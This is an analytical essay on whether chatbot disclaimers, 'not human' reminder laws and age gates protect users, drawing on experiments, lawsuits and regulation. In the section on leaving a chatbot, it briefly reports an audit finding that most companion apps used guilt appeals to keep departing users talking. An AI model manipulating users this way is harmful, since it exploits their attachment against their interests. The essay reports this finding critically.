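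Among a million users, 60,000 would behave more safely, which is a good result for one line of text. But the company couldn't say that the other 940,000 had chosen to take the risk, because 500,000 of them never noticed the disclaimer and 200,000 misunderstood it. Only the 240,000 who understood the warning and carried on anyway come close to making the choice that defenders of notices have in mind.

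### Warnings people see every day

Chatbot users see the same disclaimer repeatedly. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* describes habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, which computer security researchers also call "warning fatigue". The review *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings* cites a study in which the time people spent on a repeated message fell from about 15 seconds to 2 within three exposures. Brain scans in other research showed a sharp drop in visual processing the second time a warning appeared.

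These findings don't prove that people forget the warning, since someone who has read a sentence once doesn't need another 15 seconds to read it again. One reading may be enough if the sentence states a simple fact. But a user has to remember "Check important info" when an answer matters, perhaps months after she last looked at the line.

According to *When information security depends on font size*, habituation can also spread to new warnings that look like familiar notifications. If a company has shown the same small line for two years, users may therefore overlook a new and more serious warning in the same style. If the share of users who notice the warning fell from 50% to 10% in the invented example, only 1.2% of users would change what they do.

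A company could save warnings for risky moments, but it will sometimes misjudge which moments are risky. OpenAI already scores messages for signs of self-harm, according to the Raine family's complaint, so it may have much of the information it needs to judge the risk of self-harm.

### People who trust the chatbot less

A longer warning can change what people think of chatbots. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, randomly divided 500 American adults into five groups. One group of 116 saw only the generic line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of a simulated chat. The other four groups first read a series of cards, each of which described a risk, showed a flawed conversation about health and explained the flaw. In one, a user mentions a "partner" and the chatbot assumes the partner is a husband.

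Two of these four groups read about the risks of chatbots in general, and two read about risks specific to health. Within each pair, one group also read cards on how chatbots work, including that they generate text by probability. All 500 people then went through the same five scripted conversations, about diabetes, low mood, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating.

Afterwards, trust in chatbots for health information averaged 3.13 out of 5 among people who had seen only the generic line and 2.73 among those who had read cards, a difference of a little under half a standard deviation (*d* = −0.45). If the scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of the people who read cards trusted chatbots less than the average person who had seen only the line. Cards about health lowered trust somewhat more than cards about risks in general. Explaining how chatbots work made little further difference,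 and the small effect could have been due to chance.

The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot for health questions, although the researchers had also expected them to. Confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without, a difference that chance could easily produce (*p* = .227). Many participants wrote that they should check important information, but few said what they would check or how. One concluded that chatbots either were useless or "require a structured way of using" them.

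Among people who saw only the generic line, those who knew least about AI were the most confident and the most trusting. If the cards made this group less sure of themselves, their judgement may have improved, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether anyone made better decisions.

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be using a chatbot and a web search for different purposes. The cards made people favour chatbots less for medical questions and for help with living with a condition or impairment. For emotional companionship, every group preferred chatbots, and the cards made no clear difference (*p* = .596). But a web search offers little companionship, so the answers might have been different if the alternative had been a friend or a helpline.

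The experiment had no group without a disclaimer, so it can't show whether the generic line lowered trust or whether trust would have averaged 3.13 anyway. It shows only that several minutes of teaching left trust lower than the single line did. It measured trust in the same sitting, so the effect may fade.

This result partly supports defenders of notices, because people responded to clear information, and those who knew least about AI responded most. But it supports them only if companies give users that kind of information, and neither OpenAI's disclaimer nor Character.AI's comes close to doing so. The result gives more support to the third position. If a few cards can correct misplaced trust, a company that shows only the generic line has probably not done all it reasonably could. The company could answer that Zhou and colleagues paid their participants $6 to read the cards, and that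 its own users would skip them, as most people skipped NameDrop's privacy policy.

### Why lower trust can leave people worse off

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly, and a user follows 80% of its answers whether they are right or wrong. A warning makes her more suspicious, and she now follows 60%. She acts on six wrong answers instead of eight, but also on 54 correct ones instead of 72. Whether she is better off depends on what the answers were about, since avoiding two wrong doses of medicine could easily be worth losing 18 good recipes.

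A better warning would help users reject wrong answers and keep correct ones. To find out whether a disclaimer does this, researchers have to record separately what people do with good advice and with bad advice.

### What people do with the advice

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, ran an experiment with 400 people. Each participant answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and guessed how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. After each answer, they saw advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and could change their answer. The researchers chose the advice so that some was good and some was bad.

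For about a quarter of the participants, the advice ended with "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem", because the chatbot might not know the full context. Another group saw the advice with no addition. (The remaining two groups saw advice with uncertain words highlighted, or advice that left out the final answer.)

On the logic questions, people without the disclaimer switched to the chatbot's answer 66% of the time when it was right, and 56% of the time when switching didn't help. With the disclaimer, the figures were 71% and 44%. Bo and colleagues divide the first figure by the second, so someone who follows good and bad advice equally often has a ratio of 1. The ratio was 1.17 without the disclaimer and 1.62 with it (*p* = .04), so the disclaimer seems to have helped people tell good advice from bad. This is the best experimental evidence here that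 a short notice can inform a choice.

There are several reasons not to rely heavily on this result. The disclaimer did not clearly improve the ratio on the jar task. Across both tasks, the study made twelve such comparisons between a kind of advice and the plain version, and only the disclaimer's effect on the ratio for the logic questions was statistically significant. If the twelve had been independent, chance alone would have produced at least one significant result almost half the time. The disclaimer also didn't significantly raise the share of logic questions people got right, and people who saw it still followed bad advice 44% of the time.

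The setting also differed from ordinary use. The disclaimer told people to verify the answer, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, so they could only think again, whereas at home they could look the answer up. On the other hand, everyone had already worked on the question alone, which many users never do. Participants also saw the disclaimer only four times, too few to show its effect after months of use. Bo and colleagues expect that the effect might wear off.

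*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested OpenAI's wording on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student diagnosed three cases written to fit either of two diagnoses, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other diagnosis was correct. A randomly chosen group also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students who saw the warning changed 15.9% of their diagnoses, compared with 15.3% among those who did not.

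This result gives weaker support to the view that notices mainly shift blame than the word "fail" in the title suggests. The students rarely took the advice even without a warning, so a warning could not have reduced their reliance on it much. The estimate is also imprecise, and is compatible with the warning halving the odds that a student changed a diagnosis or more than doubling them. Both diagnoses fitted each case, so switching wasn't a mistake, and the experiment can't show whether the warning improved anyone's judgement. Patients with no medical training might also respond quite differently.

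In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) review research on false answers from chatbots, including both experiments. They conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they considered. They also distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly. So when a warning changes nothing, researchers often can't tell whether people overlooked it, disbelieved it, or believed it but didn't check the answer.

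A disclaimer might even increase trust. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), a survey of 52 people, one participant felt more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. This evidence is weak and exploratory. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at an average of 3.12 out of 5 even for texts that had no disclaimer, which suggests that these ratings are unreliable.

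### Helping users find the errors

Even without a disclaimer, users may learn from experience how far to trust a chatbot, but they may need to find out whether its answers were right. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss difficult questions with an AI assistant that either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the good assistant 67% of the time and the bad one 21%. Without that feedback, the bad assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the good one 38%, so they had not learned which kind they had.

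This weakens the argument that adults need no detailed warning because everyone knows chatbots make things up. A person can know that in general and still believe an assistant that has been wrong every time. Users notice some mistakes quickly, such as a bad recipe that fails the same evening, but a mistake on a tax return may not come to light for a year.

Companies can make errors easier to catch. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people factual questions along with answers from an invented chatbot called Theta. When Theta explained its answers, people relied more on both right and wrong ones. When it gave clickable sources, people relied more on right answers and less on wrong ones. They also relied less on a wrong answer if the explanation contradicted itself.

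The warning "Check important info" leaves the user to find something to check the answer against, but a chatbot that cites a source saves her much of that work. In Calabresi's terms, the company has lowered the user's cost of avoiding the accident, so it has a better case for expecting her to avoid it. The sources have to be real, and the citations ChatGPT gave the New York lawyers were not.

Telling people where a system tends to fail also looks promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which this helped people spot errors in three kinds of task, though they caution that there is still little evidence. A company could tell users, for example, that its chatbot often invents court decisions. This would be fairer to Dana, the flooring contractor who filed three invented cases, than telling her that the chatbot can make mistakes.

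These results favour the third position, though they don't show that a general disclaimer is useless. A company that knows where its chatbot fails but mentions only "mistakes" is withholding the useful part of the warning.

### Warnings about emotional harm

All the experiments on reliance involved answers that a person could accept or reject. A user who doubts a dose or a court citation can, in principle, check it against a reliable source. The lonely man talking to his companion chatbot has no such answer to check. He also doesn't get the feedback that helped people in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, because nobody tells him afterward that the conversation was a mistake.

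Users also have good reason to act on a warning about wrong answers, because nobody wants one. But with a companion chatbot, the feature that creates the danger may be the one the user came for. After reading the cards, one participant in the study by Zhou and colleagues wrote that they wouldn't use ChatGPT at all if it didn't seem so human-like. A warning about attachment may succeed at every stage before motivation and fail there, because following it means giving up something the user enjoys.

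Someone following the advice of Wogalter and colleagues could write a better warning than the current ones, such as "Caution: some people who chat here every day stop seeing their friends and feel worse. If you have cancelled plans to stay here, call someone today." None of these experiments tested anything like it, but it might work for the lonely man, especially in the first few weeks, before he has much to give up.

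A better warning would probably do less for someone in a crisis. A helpline referral is already much closer to a good warning than a disclaimer is, because it comes at the right moment and tells the person what to do. Adam Raine died by suicide even though, if OpenAI's count of its referrals is right, he had received far more specific advice than "ChatGPT can make mistakes".

This evidence doesn't rule out that warnings reduce emotional harm, so it only weakly supports the view that notices merely shift blame. But it gives almost no support to a company that cites an accuracy disclaimer after a user has become isolated or suicidal. At most, such a disclaimer could have made the user doubt the chatbot's facts, while a reminder that the bot is not a person at least concerns the user's relationship with it.

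## Whether knowing that a chatbot is not a person protects its users

Lawmakers who require chatbots to state that they are not human seem to assume that users grow attached because they forget, or never realise, what a chatbot is, and that a reminder protects them by correcting this mistake. That is true of some users, such as Thongbue Wongbandue, who might have stayed at home if he had understood that nobody was waiting for him in New York. But the lonely man of 40 has known all along that his companion is software, so a reminder would not correct any mistake.

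A reminder that a chatbot is not a person could also help users who already know it. People absorbed in a film know that they are watching actors, but they still come out of the story when someone turns on the lights. A line on the screen might likewise interrupt users long enough for them to notice how late it is. So evidence that users already know what a chatbot is weakens the case for reminders but doesn't refute it.

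### What the laws require

New York has the simplest rule. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) requires companies that offer AI companions to tell users that they are "not communicating with a human". Companies must give this notice at the start of a conversation, though once a day is enough. If the conversation continues, they must repeat the notice at least every three hours. The law took effect on 5 November 2025, according to *New York Laws “RAISE” the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, a summary by the law firm Nelson Mullins. The preceding section, in Counsel Stack's *New York § 1701*, requires companies to refer users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm to a crisis service.

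Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, a company must tell adults that a companion chatbot is not human only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person about this. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must always tell her that she is talking to AI, and at least every three hours it must remind her that the chatbot is not human and that she should take a break. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* shows that an earlier version of the bill required reminders for everyone.

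SB 243 also regulates what the chatbot does. A company may not run a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which must include crisis referrals. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from showing minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct, and it must warn all users that companion chatbots may not suit some minors. From July 2027, it must report each year how many crisis referrals it made. The law lets injured users sue. Its duties add to those in other laws, so showing every required reminder doesn't excuse a company from its other legal duties.

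China's rules took effect on 15 July 2026. They cover services that imitate a human personality and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). The draft required companies to tell users at login, and again every two hours, that they were dealing with AI, according to Scientific American's *China’s Plans for Humanlike AI Could Set the Tone for Global AI*. The final rules may set a different interval. They also require safety assessments, measures against addiction, and extra protection for minors and the elderly. Companies must promptly identify and respond to risks to users and give users a convenient way to leave, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*.

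The rule about leaving addresses a problem that a reminder can't fix, because a user can know that the character is not human and still feel guilty about leaving it. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, when users said goodbye. In a separate test, these tactics kept ordinary people talking.

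The three-hour interval also misses many users. In New York, someone who chats for two hours every evening would see the same notice once a day. In California, an adult with the same habit might never see a notice, and a 15-year-old would see the first disclosure but not the reminder to take a break.

### Users who already know

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that repeatedly reminding people they are talking to a chatbot may not work and may do harm. Laestadius is a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and Campos-Castillo studies media and technology at Michigan State University. Their opinion article in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* draws on other research and does not itself test reminders. A UW-Milwaukee press release, *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, summarises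 their argument.

The best-supported claim in *Should chatbots remind you that they're not real?* (Kokal, 2026) is that people in relationships with chatbots usually know they are talking to a chatbot and become attached anyway. Laestadius told Kokal that Replika users in an earlier study, which Laestadius co-wrote, had formed friendships and romances with the chatbot while "fully aware of its status". That study analysed posts in an online forum, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. People who join a forum about Replika already know what it is, so the study was unlikely to find many who took it for a person. It does show that people can become attached to a chatbot they know is not a person, but not how many users elsewhere mistake a chatbot for one.

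In a survey described in the same review, 827 users of companion chatbots widely acknowledged the risk of dependency. This supports defenders of notices, because these users seem to know about the danger itself as well as that the chatbot is not a person. But a person can accept that some users become dependent without noticing that she is one of them. In another survey in the review, 76% of 1,000 users had questionnaire scores indicating light to moderate dependence.

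Laestadius and Campos-Castillo add that chatbots attract users partly because they are machines. Users believe that a chatbot won't judge them, tease them or turn the whole school against them, so they confide in it. Decades of research show that confiding makes people feel closer. *She’s Like a Person but Better* (2025), a study of heavy ChatGPT and Replika users, similarly describes the appeal of both humanlike and non-humanlike qualities. Telling users who want a listener that can't gossip that a chatbot is not a person can therefore add to the chatbot's appeal.

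From this they infer that reminders could make people confide more and so become more attached. That is a conjecture, and it fits awkwardly with their first claim. If users already know that the chatbot is not human, they learn nothing new from a reminder, so it is unclear why one would make them confide more. The explanation would have to be that the reminder brings a known fact to mind, but that might also weaken the attachment, as lawmakers hope. Only an experiment could show which effect is larger.

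Their worry about distress is somewhat better supported. They cite research on a "bittersweet paradox", in which people take comfort from a chatbot but are sad that it is artificial. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be no one else. A reminder could easily make such a person feel worse. It could also prompt them to look for someone else to talk to, though a single sentence may well not be enough to do that.

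The most serious risk they raise is that a reminder could contribute to suicidal thoughts in a vulnerable user who longs to be with the chatbot. This is speculation. They cite the final message of one young person who died by suicide, but it doesn't show that a reminder played any part. Laestadius also told Kokal that some Replika users had described feeling suicidal after the chatbot behaved unexpectedly. That is better evidence of how much some users depend on the illusion, but a companion that suddenly turns erratic may upset someone far more than a notice she has seen many times.

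Neither of them opposes all disclosure. Laestadius thinks the law should forbid chatbots from lying about what they are, and both want research on when companies should send reminders and when they should withhold them. New York's rule, section 1702, makes no exception that would let companies withhold reminders from a user in crisis.

### A machine that seems to have feelings

Someone can accept that a chatbot is not human and still feel that it has a mind. *Beyond humanism*, an article about companion chatbots, describes users who know they are talking to a computer but feel they are talking to "someone". In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) compare this impression to seeing a face in an object such as a cloud, which doesn't disappear when the viewer knows it is only a cloud. They also cite an animation by Fritz Heider and Marianne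 Simmel in which viewers saw geometric shapes chase, fight and fear each other. Freire and colleagues claim only that knowledge "may be insufficient" to prevent such responses to chatbots. Their paper is a conceptual review, and this is about as much as it can support.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 adults to chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Those who chatted rated how humanlike Replika was and how far they thought it had consciousness, feelings and the ability to act. They had no reason to think a person was typing, since the survey referred to "the Replika chatbot".

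On average, chatting with Replika did not significantly change people's loneliness, social health or relationships compared with playing word games. But those who most wanted company tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and people who saw it that way reported that it affected their interactions with friends and family more.

"Impact" here could be good or bad. Participants rated it from harmful to helpful, with 4 as neutral, and Guingrich and Graziano measured the distance from 4, so a harmful 2 and a helpful 6 count as equally large. They randomised who chatted with Replika but not how humanlike it seemed, so some other trait could have led the same people both to humanise the chatbot and to report a large impact.

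If a feeling that the chatbot has a mind does produce these effects, telling users it is not human addresses the wrong belief. Telling them it "is unable to feel human emotion" would come closer. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *How to signal chatbots aren't human*, that New York requires companies to say this as well. But Section 1702 as now in force doesn't contain those words, so a company can comply without mentioning feelings.

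Even a much fuller explanation may not change what people believe about a chatbot's mind. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) divided 470 American adults into four groups. Three groups each watched a different video of under five minutes, which presented language models (the systems behind chatbots) as machines, tools or companions. The fourth group watched no video. Everyone then rated how much these models have each of 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or feeling tired.

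People who watched the companion video gave higher ratings of mental capacities than the other groups. The machine and tool videos affected some other attitudes, such as trust, but not these ratings. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a second experiment with 604 people, in which the machine video also made people less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers. The machine video may therefore help someone who is checking facts.

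The ratings may have been low from the start, leaving the machine video little to reduce. The videos were also about language models in general, and a person may think differently about a companion she has talked to for months. But if several minutes of explanation didn't weaken these beliefs, a one-line disclaimer probably won't.

Companies can also encourage the beliefs that a notice is meant to correct. According to *Beyond humanism*, Replika's website describes the chatbot as "The AI companion who cares". The slogan identifies Replika as AI but suggests that it has feelings, so a user could know that she is not talking to a human and still believe that the chatbot cares about her.

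### Whether people tell a machine more

*Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes a small experiment in which Gabriella Warren-Smith and colleagues had 22 adults talk to two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. Participants wrote more to Sam, found Sam more comforting, and rated Sam as more capable of feeling and acting. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people confide in chatbots because they are not human.

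Most participants suspected that Sam was a chatbot too. The label seems to have changed how they behaved even though they did not believe it. This gives some support to reminders, because a notice might also affect users who already know that a chatbot is not a person.

Other results from the same experiment fit Laestadius and Campos-Castillo better. People wrote less to D12, but their answers expressed stronger emotions, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier. The conversations were short and covered fairly safe subjects such as work, health and personal goals. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life*, a review, reports that humanlike features in counselling chatbots sometimes reduce disclosure. These findings might be reconciled if people talk more to a human about their goals but more to a machine about what shames them. That is a guess, and 22 people are too few to settle much.

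In a 2024 experiment, Yidan Yin, Nan Jia and Cheryl Wakslak found that AI-written replies could make people feel heard, but that people felt less heard when told a reply came from AI. A reminder that had this effect on a companion chatbot's user might weaken her attachment, or it might leave her just as attached and lonelier. The finding is compatible with both the first outcome, which lawmakers hope for, and the second, which Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear.

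### Attachment that begins with an email

*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a route to dependence that doesn't involve a companion app or a false belief. A worker asks ChatGPT to help with a tense email to a colleague, complains about the colleague, and gets a sympathetic reply. She goes back the next time she is upset. The paper cites a nationally representative American survey in which about 25% of users said they had turned to AI for emotional support.

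The main evidence comes from an earlier trial, run in collaboration with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those who had talked about personal matters, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who could talk about anything, the fall was 5.4% and the rise 9.5%. The preferences of people who kept to impersonal topics hardly changed.

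This could happen without anyone mistaking ChatGPT for a person. Shi and colleagues think that people revise their opinion of how well AI can support them, and some of them may be right to. If so, a notice has no mistaken belief to correct. Current reminders, which come after three hours, would never have appeared, because twenty-eight five-minute conversations add up to only two hours and twenty minutes.

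These results seem to conflict with those of Guingrich and Graziano, who found no overall effect on relationships after three weeks and, in a follow-up four weeks later, found that the word games had been more habit-forming than Replika. But the two trials measured different things. A person who says she would rather take a problem to an AI may not yet see any less of her friends, and may never do so. The preferences were self-reported, as Shi and colleagues acknowledge, so they are weak evidence of actual isolation. Both trials were also much shorter than the months of conversation in the lawsuits.

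Shi and colleagues want the law to clearly cover general-purpose chatbots, and they propose two notices that address the danger more directly. At sign-up, the company would tell users that the chatbot may come to provide emotional support and may reduce their preference for human connection. During a conversation, it would tell them when the chatbot had moved from helping with a task to providing emotional support. They also propose prompts to talk to a friend or a professional, limits on what the chatbot remembers from emotional conversations, and an end to training that rewards engagement.

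The first notice would warn the lonely man about attachment, which current disclaimers do not do. The second would reach him at a more useful moment than a notice at sign-up, but the company would have to examine his conversations for emotional content. No evidence yet supports either notice, and people may get used to them as they do to other warnings.

### The case for reminders

Some users mistake a chatbot for a person, and they have the most to gain from a reminder that it is not one. ConnectSafely's *AI Isn’t Human, But It Can Feel as Though It Is* cites a 2026 assessment of AI toys by Common Sense Media, which found that young children "cannot reliably distinguish AI from real people". Adults with dementia or delusions may have similar trouble. Notices cost companies almost nothing, and an expert panel of the American Psychological Association has encouraged developers to include them.

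California's reasonable-person test is a poor fit for users like Wongbandue. A company could argue that no reasonable person would have believed "Big sis Billie" was human, and the argument might succeed even though he apparently did believe it. Because the law doesn't explain how to apply the test, Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) suggests that companies may want to disclose that their chatbots are AI anyway. New York avoids the problem by requiring disclosure to all users.

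Repeated reminders that a chatbot is not a person cost the company little, but they can still harm users. Suppose that in a hypothetical group of 1,000 companion chatbot users, 10 think they are talking to a person, and the reminders correct five of them. If correcting one such belief is worth as much as preventing one episode of serious distress, the reminders do more harm than good once they seriously distress more than five of the other 990 users, or about 0.5%. Nobody knows whether the real share is higher or lower.

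This comparison is much more favorable to a disclosure at the start of a conversation and to an honest answer whenever a user asks, because both reach deceived users while interrupting others very little. Repeated reminders should be judged by what they add to these, which may be a lot for someone who forgets or who, like Wongbandue, can no longer see the first notice.

### A trial of reminders

No published trial seems to have tested periodic reminders in real companion chats. Laestadius told Kokal that the people researchers most need to study are in emotional crisis, which is hard to imitate in a laboratory, and that ethics committees are unlikely to approve such studies easily. The chatbot companies have the relevant data, and she would like them to share it and commit to publishing the results, whatever they are.

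A useful trial would separate two messages that California combines. It could recruit adults who already use a companion app, show all of them a disclosure at the start, and randomly assign them to four groups. Each hour, one group would be reminded that the chatbot is not human, another would be reminded to take a break, a third would get both reminders, and the fourth would get neither. The researchers would follow people for at least six months and record their dependence on the chatbot, their time with friends, how much they confided, and their mood shortly after each reminder. They should decide in advance to analyze results separately for lonely people and for those who think the chatbot has feelings. If only the break reminder reduced dependence, lawmakers could keep it and drop the other.

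The trial would have to be large. Researchers would need roughly 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in dependence of a tenth of a standard deviation, and about 31,000 to have the same chance of detecting a rise in crises from 5 to 7.5 per 1,000 users. The larger number is far beyond most university studies but small for a company the size of Character.AI. Everyone in the trial should get crisis referrals, and an independent board should be able to stop it if one group starts to do worse.

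Companies can't legally withhold the required reminders in New York, so a trial there could only compare different wordings or add extra reminders. But they could make a rough comparison without showing any new notices, by checking how outcomes for their New York users changed after 5 November 2025 and how they changed over the same period in a state with no such rule. Crisis referrals became compulsory in New York at the same time, and some companies may have introduced the reminders everywhere, so the reminders' effect would be harder to isolate. The comparison would still be better evidence than any published so far.

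## Whether age gates keep children out

California's break reminders for minors apply only to users the company knows are minors, so a 15-year-old can avoid them by entering an earlier birth year. The same false answer would get her past a ban on users under 18. Any protection reserved for children depends on how the company finds out who is a child, and most online companies have simply asked users their age.

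### What a false birth date is worth

An age gate keeps out only the children who answer honestly. A child can get in by claiming to be a few years older, and lying carries no penalty that a child would notice.

The company gains as well, partly because of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a United States law of 1998. COPPA requires online services to get a parent's consent before they collect personal information from a child under 13. It covers services aimed at children, but covers a general-audience service only if the company has "actual knowledge" that a user is under 13. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the law, says in its guidance that such a company doesn't have to ask users their age. If it does ask, without hinting at which answer will let the user in, it may rely on what users enter even when they lie.

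Suppose an 11-year-old signs up for a general-purpose chatbot. If she enters her real birth date, the company has actual knowledge that she is a child and must either get a parent's consent or refuse her. If she claims to be 20, the company gains a user and has no duties to her under COPPA unless it later learns her age, so it has a reason not to find out.

A decent argument for this standard is that if every website had to check ages, people would have to identify themselves even to read a recipe. The argument is weaker for chatbots, because a recipe site collects almost no information about its readers, while a chatbot user may mention her homework, her teachers and her birthday within a week. COPPA also covers only personal data, and only for children under 13, so it would not have applied to Sewell Setzer at 14 or Adam Raine at 16.

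### How many children give a false age

The best figures come from social media. In October 2022, Ofcom, the British communications regulator, published a survey of about 1,000 social media users aged 8 to 17. Among those with a profile of their own, 32% had one that gave their age as 18 or over. In research Ofcom published in 2024, the figure was 22%.

Many of these children did not intend to pose as adults. An 8-year-old who wants an account on a service with a minimum age of 13 has to add five years to her age. When she turns 13 and could have joined honestly, the service lists her as 18. A company that relies on old sign-up data will therefore treat some 13-year-olds as adults because of the false age they gave in primary school.

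These surveys probably understate the problem for a chatbot that admits only adults. The social media services admit anyone 13 or older, so most teenagers had no need to claim to be 18. If a service bars everyone under 18 and relies on an age gate, every remaining minor user has got past the gate.

Many minors use chatbots. A December 2025 Pew Research Center study, cited in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 that autumn, and nearly a third said they used chatbots daily. A 2025 Common Sense Media survey, cited in Tulfo and Liu's *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (2026), found that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once and about a third had turned to chatbots for social interaction and emotional support. The 72% includes teenagers who tried a companion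 only briefly, so the share who sought social interaction and emotional support is a better guide to how many might become attached.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the minors who gave chatbot companies a false age. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chat for minors, it said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users, but that figure was based on the ages users had entered themselves.

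### Ofcom's view of self-declaration

Britain's Online Safety Act requires some services, including those that allow pornography or content promoting suicide, to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children away from such content. In its January 2025 guidance, Ofcom said that neither self-declaration of age nor terms of service forbidding children to use the service meet this standard. A self-declared age gate combined with a "do not sign up" clause, which is roughly what Character.AI relied on for years, would therefore fail.

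Ofcom judges an age-check method on whether it is accurate, hard to get round, reliable and fair. Methods that can qualify include matching a face to a photo identity document, estimating age from a face, and checking with a bank or mobile phone operator. The duty to check ages doesn't cover every chatbot. Ofcom said in November 2024 that the Online Safety Act covers services on which users share chatbots they have made, which describes Character.AI fairly well. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time and shares nothing could fall outside the Act.

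### Documents, faces and behaviour

A genuine passport gives an exact date of birth, but it may belong to someone else, so companies usually ask for a live photograph and compare it with the passport photo. Leo, the invented 14-year-old with his cousin's passport, would have to pass that comparison too. Companies publish few error rates for the whole procedure, and adults without a current document fail it.

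Face estimation software guesses an age from a photograph, so it needs no document. In May 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of six such programs. On a large set of visa photographs, the best program was wrong by 3.1 years on average, and the programs usually made larger errors on women's faces than on men's.

An average error of three years matters a great deal near the age limit. If the errors follow a bell curve and are as often too high as too low, someone aged 17 and a half would pass as 18 about 45% of the time. The usual remedy is a buffer, which requires anyone who looks younger than, say, 25 to prove their age another way. This cuts the 17-year-old's chance of passing to about 3%, but someone aged 21 and a half would fail about 82% of the time and have to show a document. Yoti, a British company that sells this software, reports that it recognises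 99.3% of people aged 13 to 17 as under 25. That figure is impressive, but it comes from the company itself and doesn't measure how many young adults would have to show a document.

Children also find ways to get past camera-based age checks. In July 2025, users of Discord, a chat service popular with video game players, reported passing its face check by pointing their phones at a character in a game.

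With prediction from behaviour, most users don't have to do anything. The company's software estimates a user's age from signs such as when she is online, how long she has had the account and what she talks about. A child can't get past it with one false answer, but the software may need days or weeks of activity to identify her. The company also has to analyse everybody's use of the chatbot, including that of adults who never learn that the software flagged them as possibly underage.

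### A hundred million users

The number of mistakes depends on how many users are minors as well as on the quality of the test. Take a chatbot with 100 million users, 10 million of them minors, and a test that catches 90% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults. (All these figures are invented.)

The test flags 9 million minors and misses 1 million. It also flags 4.5 million of the 90 million adults, so a third of the people it flags are adults, even though it classifies 95% of all adults correctly. If only 2 million of the users were minors, the same test would flag 1.8 million minors and 4.9 million adults, so almost three-quarters of those flagged would be adults.

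How the company treats flagged users matters more than the label itself. A flagged adult loses some features until she proves her age if the company gives her a milder version of the chatbot, but she loses the whole product if it locks her out. Asking only flagged users for a document is still far less intrusive than asking everyone, because 4.5 million adults would have to prove their age instead of 90 million.

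If each of those adults spends two minutes on the check, they will spend 150,000 hours altogether. If one in a thousand of the 9 million minors would otherwise have come to serious harm, and the company's safeguards prevent it, the adults will spend about 17 hours for each child spared, which seems easy to justify. But nobody knows the real rate of harm, and this calculation leaves out the risk to privacy.

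### What adults could lose

In October 2025 Discord disclosed that attackers had broken into a customer service supplier and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Users had sent in such documents to appeal decisions about their age. At a chatbot company, too, the people most likely to upload a passport would presumably be adults whom the software had mistaken for children.

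People also tell chatbots things they would not say under their own names. A man who wants to ask about a sexual problem or a debt may decide not to if he must first show his driving licence. The company might not link his licence to his questions, but he cannot check. A phone's operating system or app store could reduce the danger by checking a document once and telling each chatbot company only that the user is an adult, so that fewer companies hold a copy.

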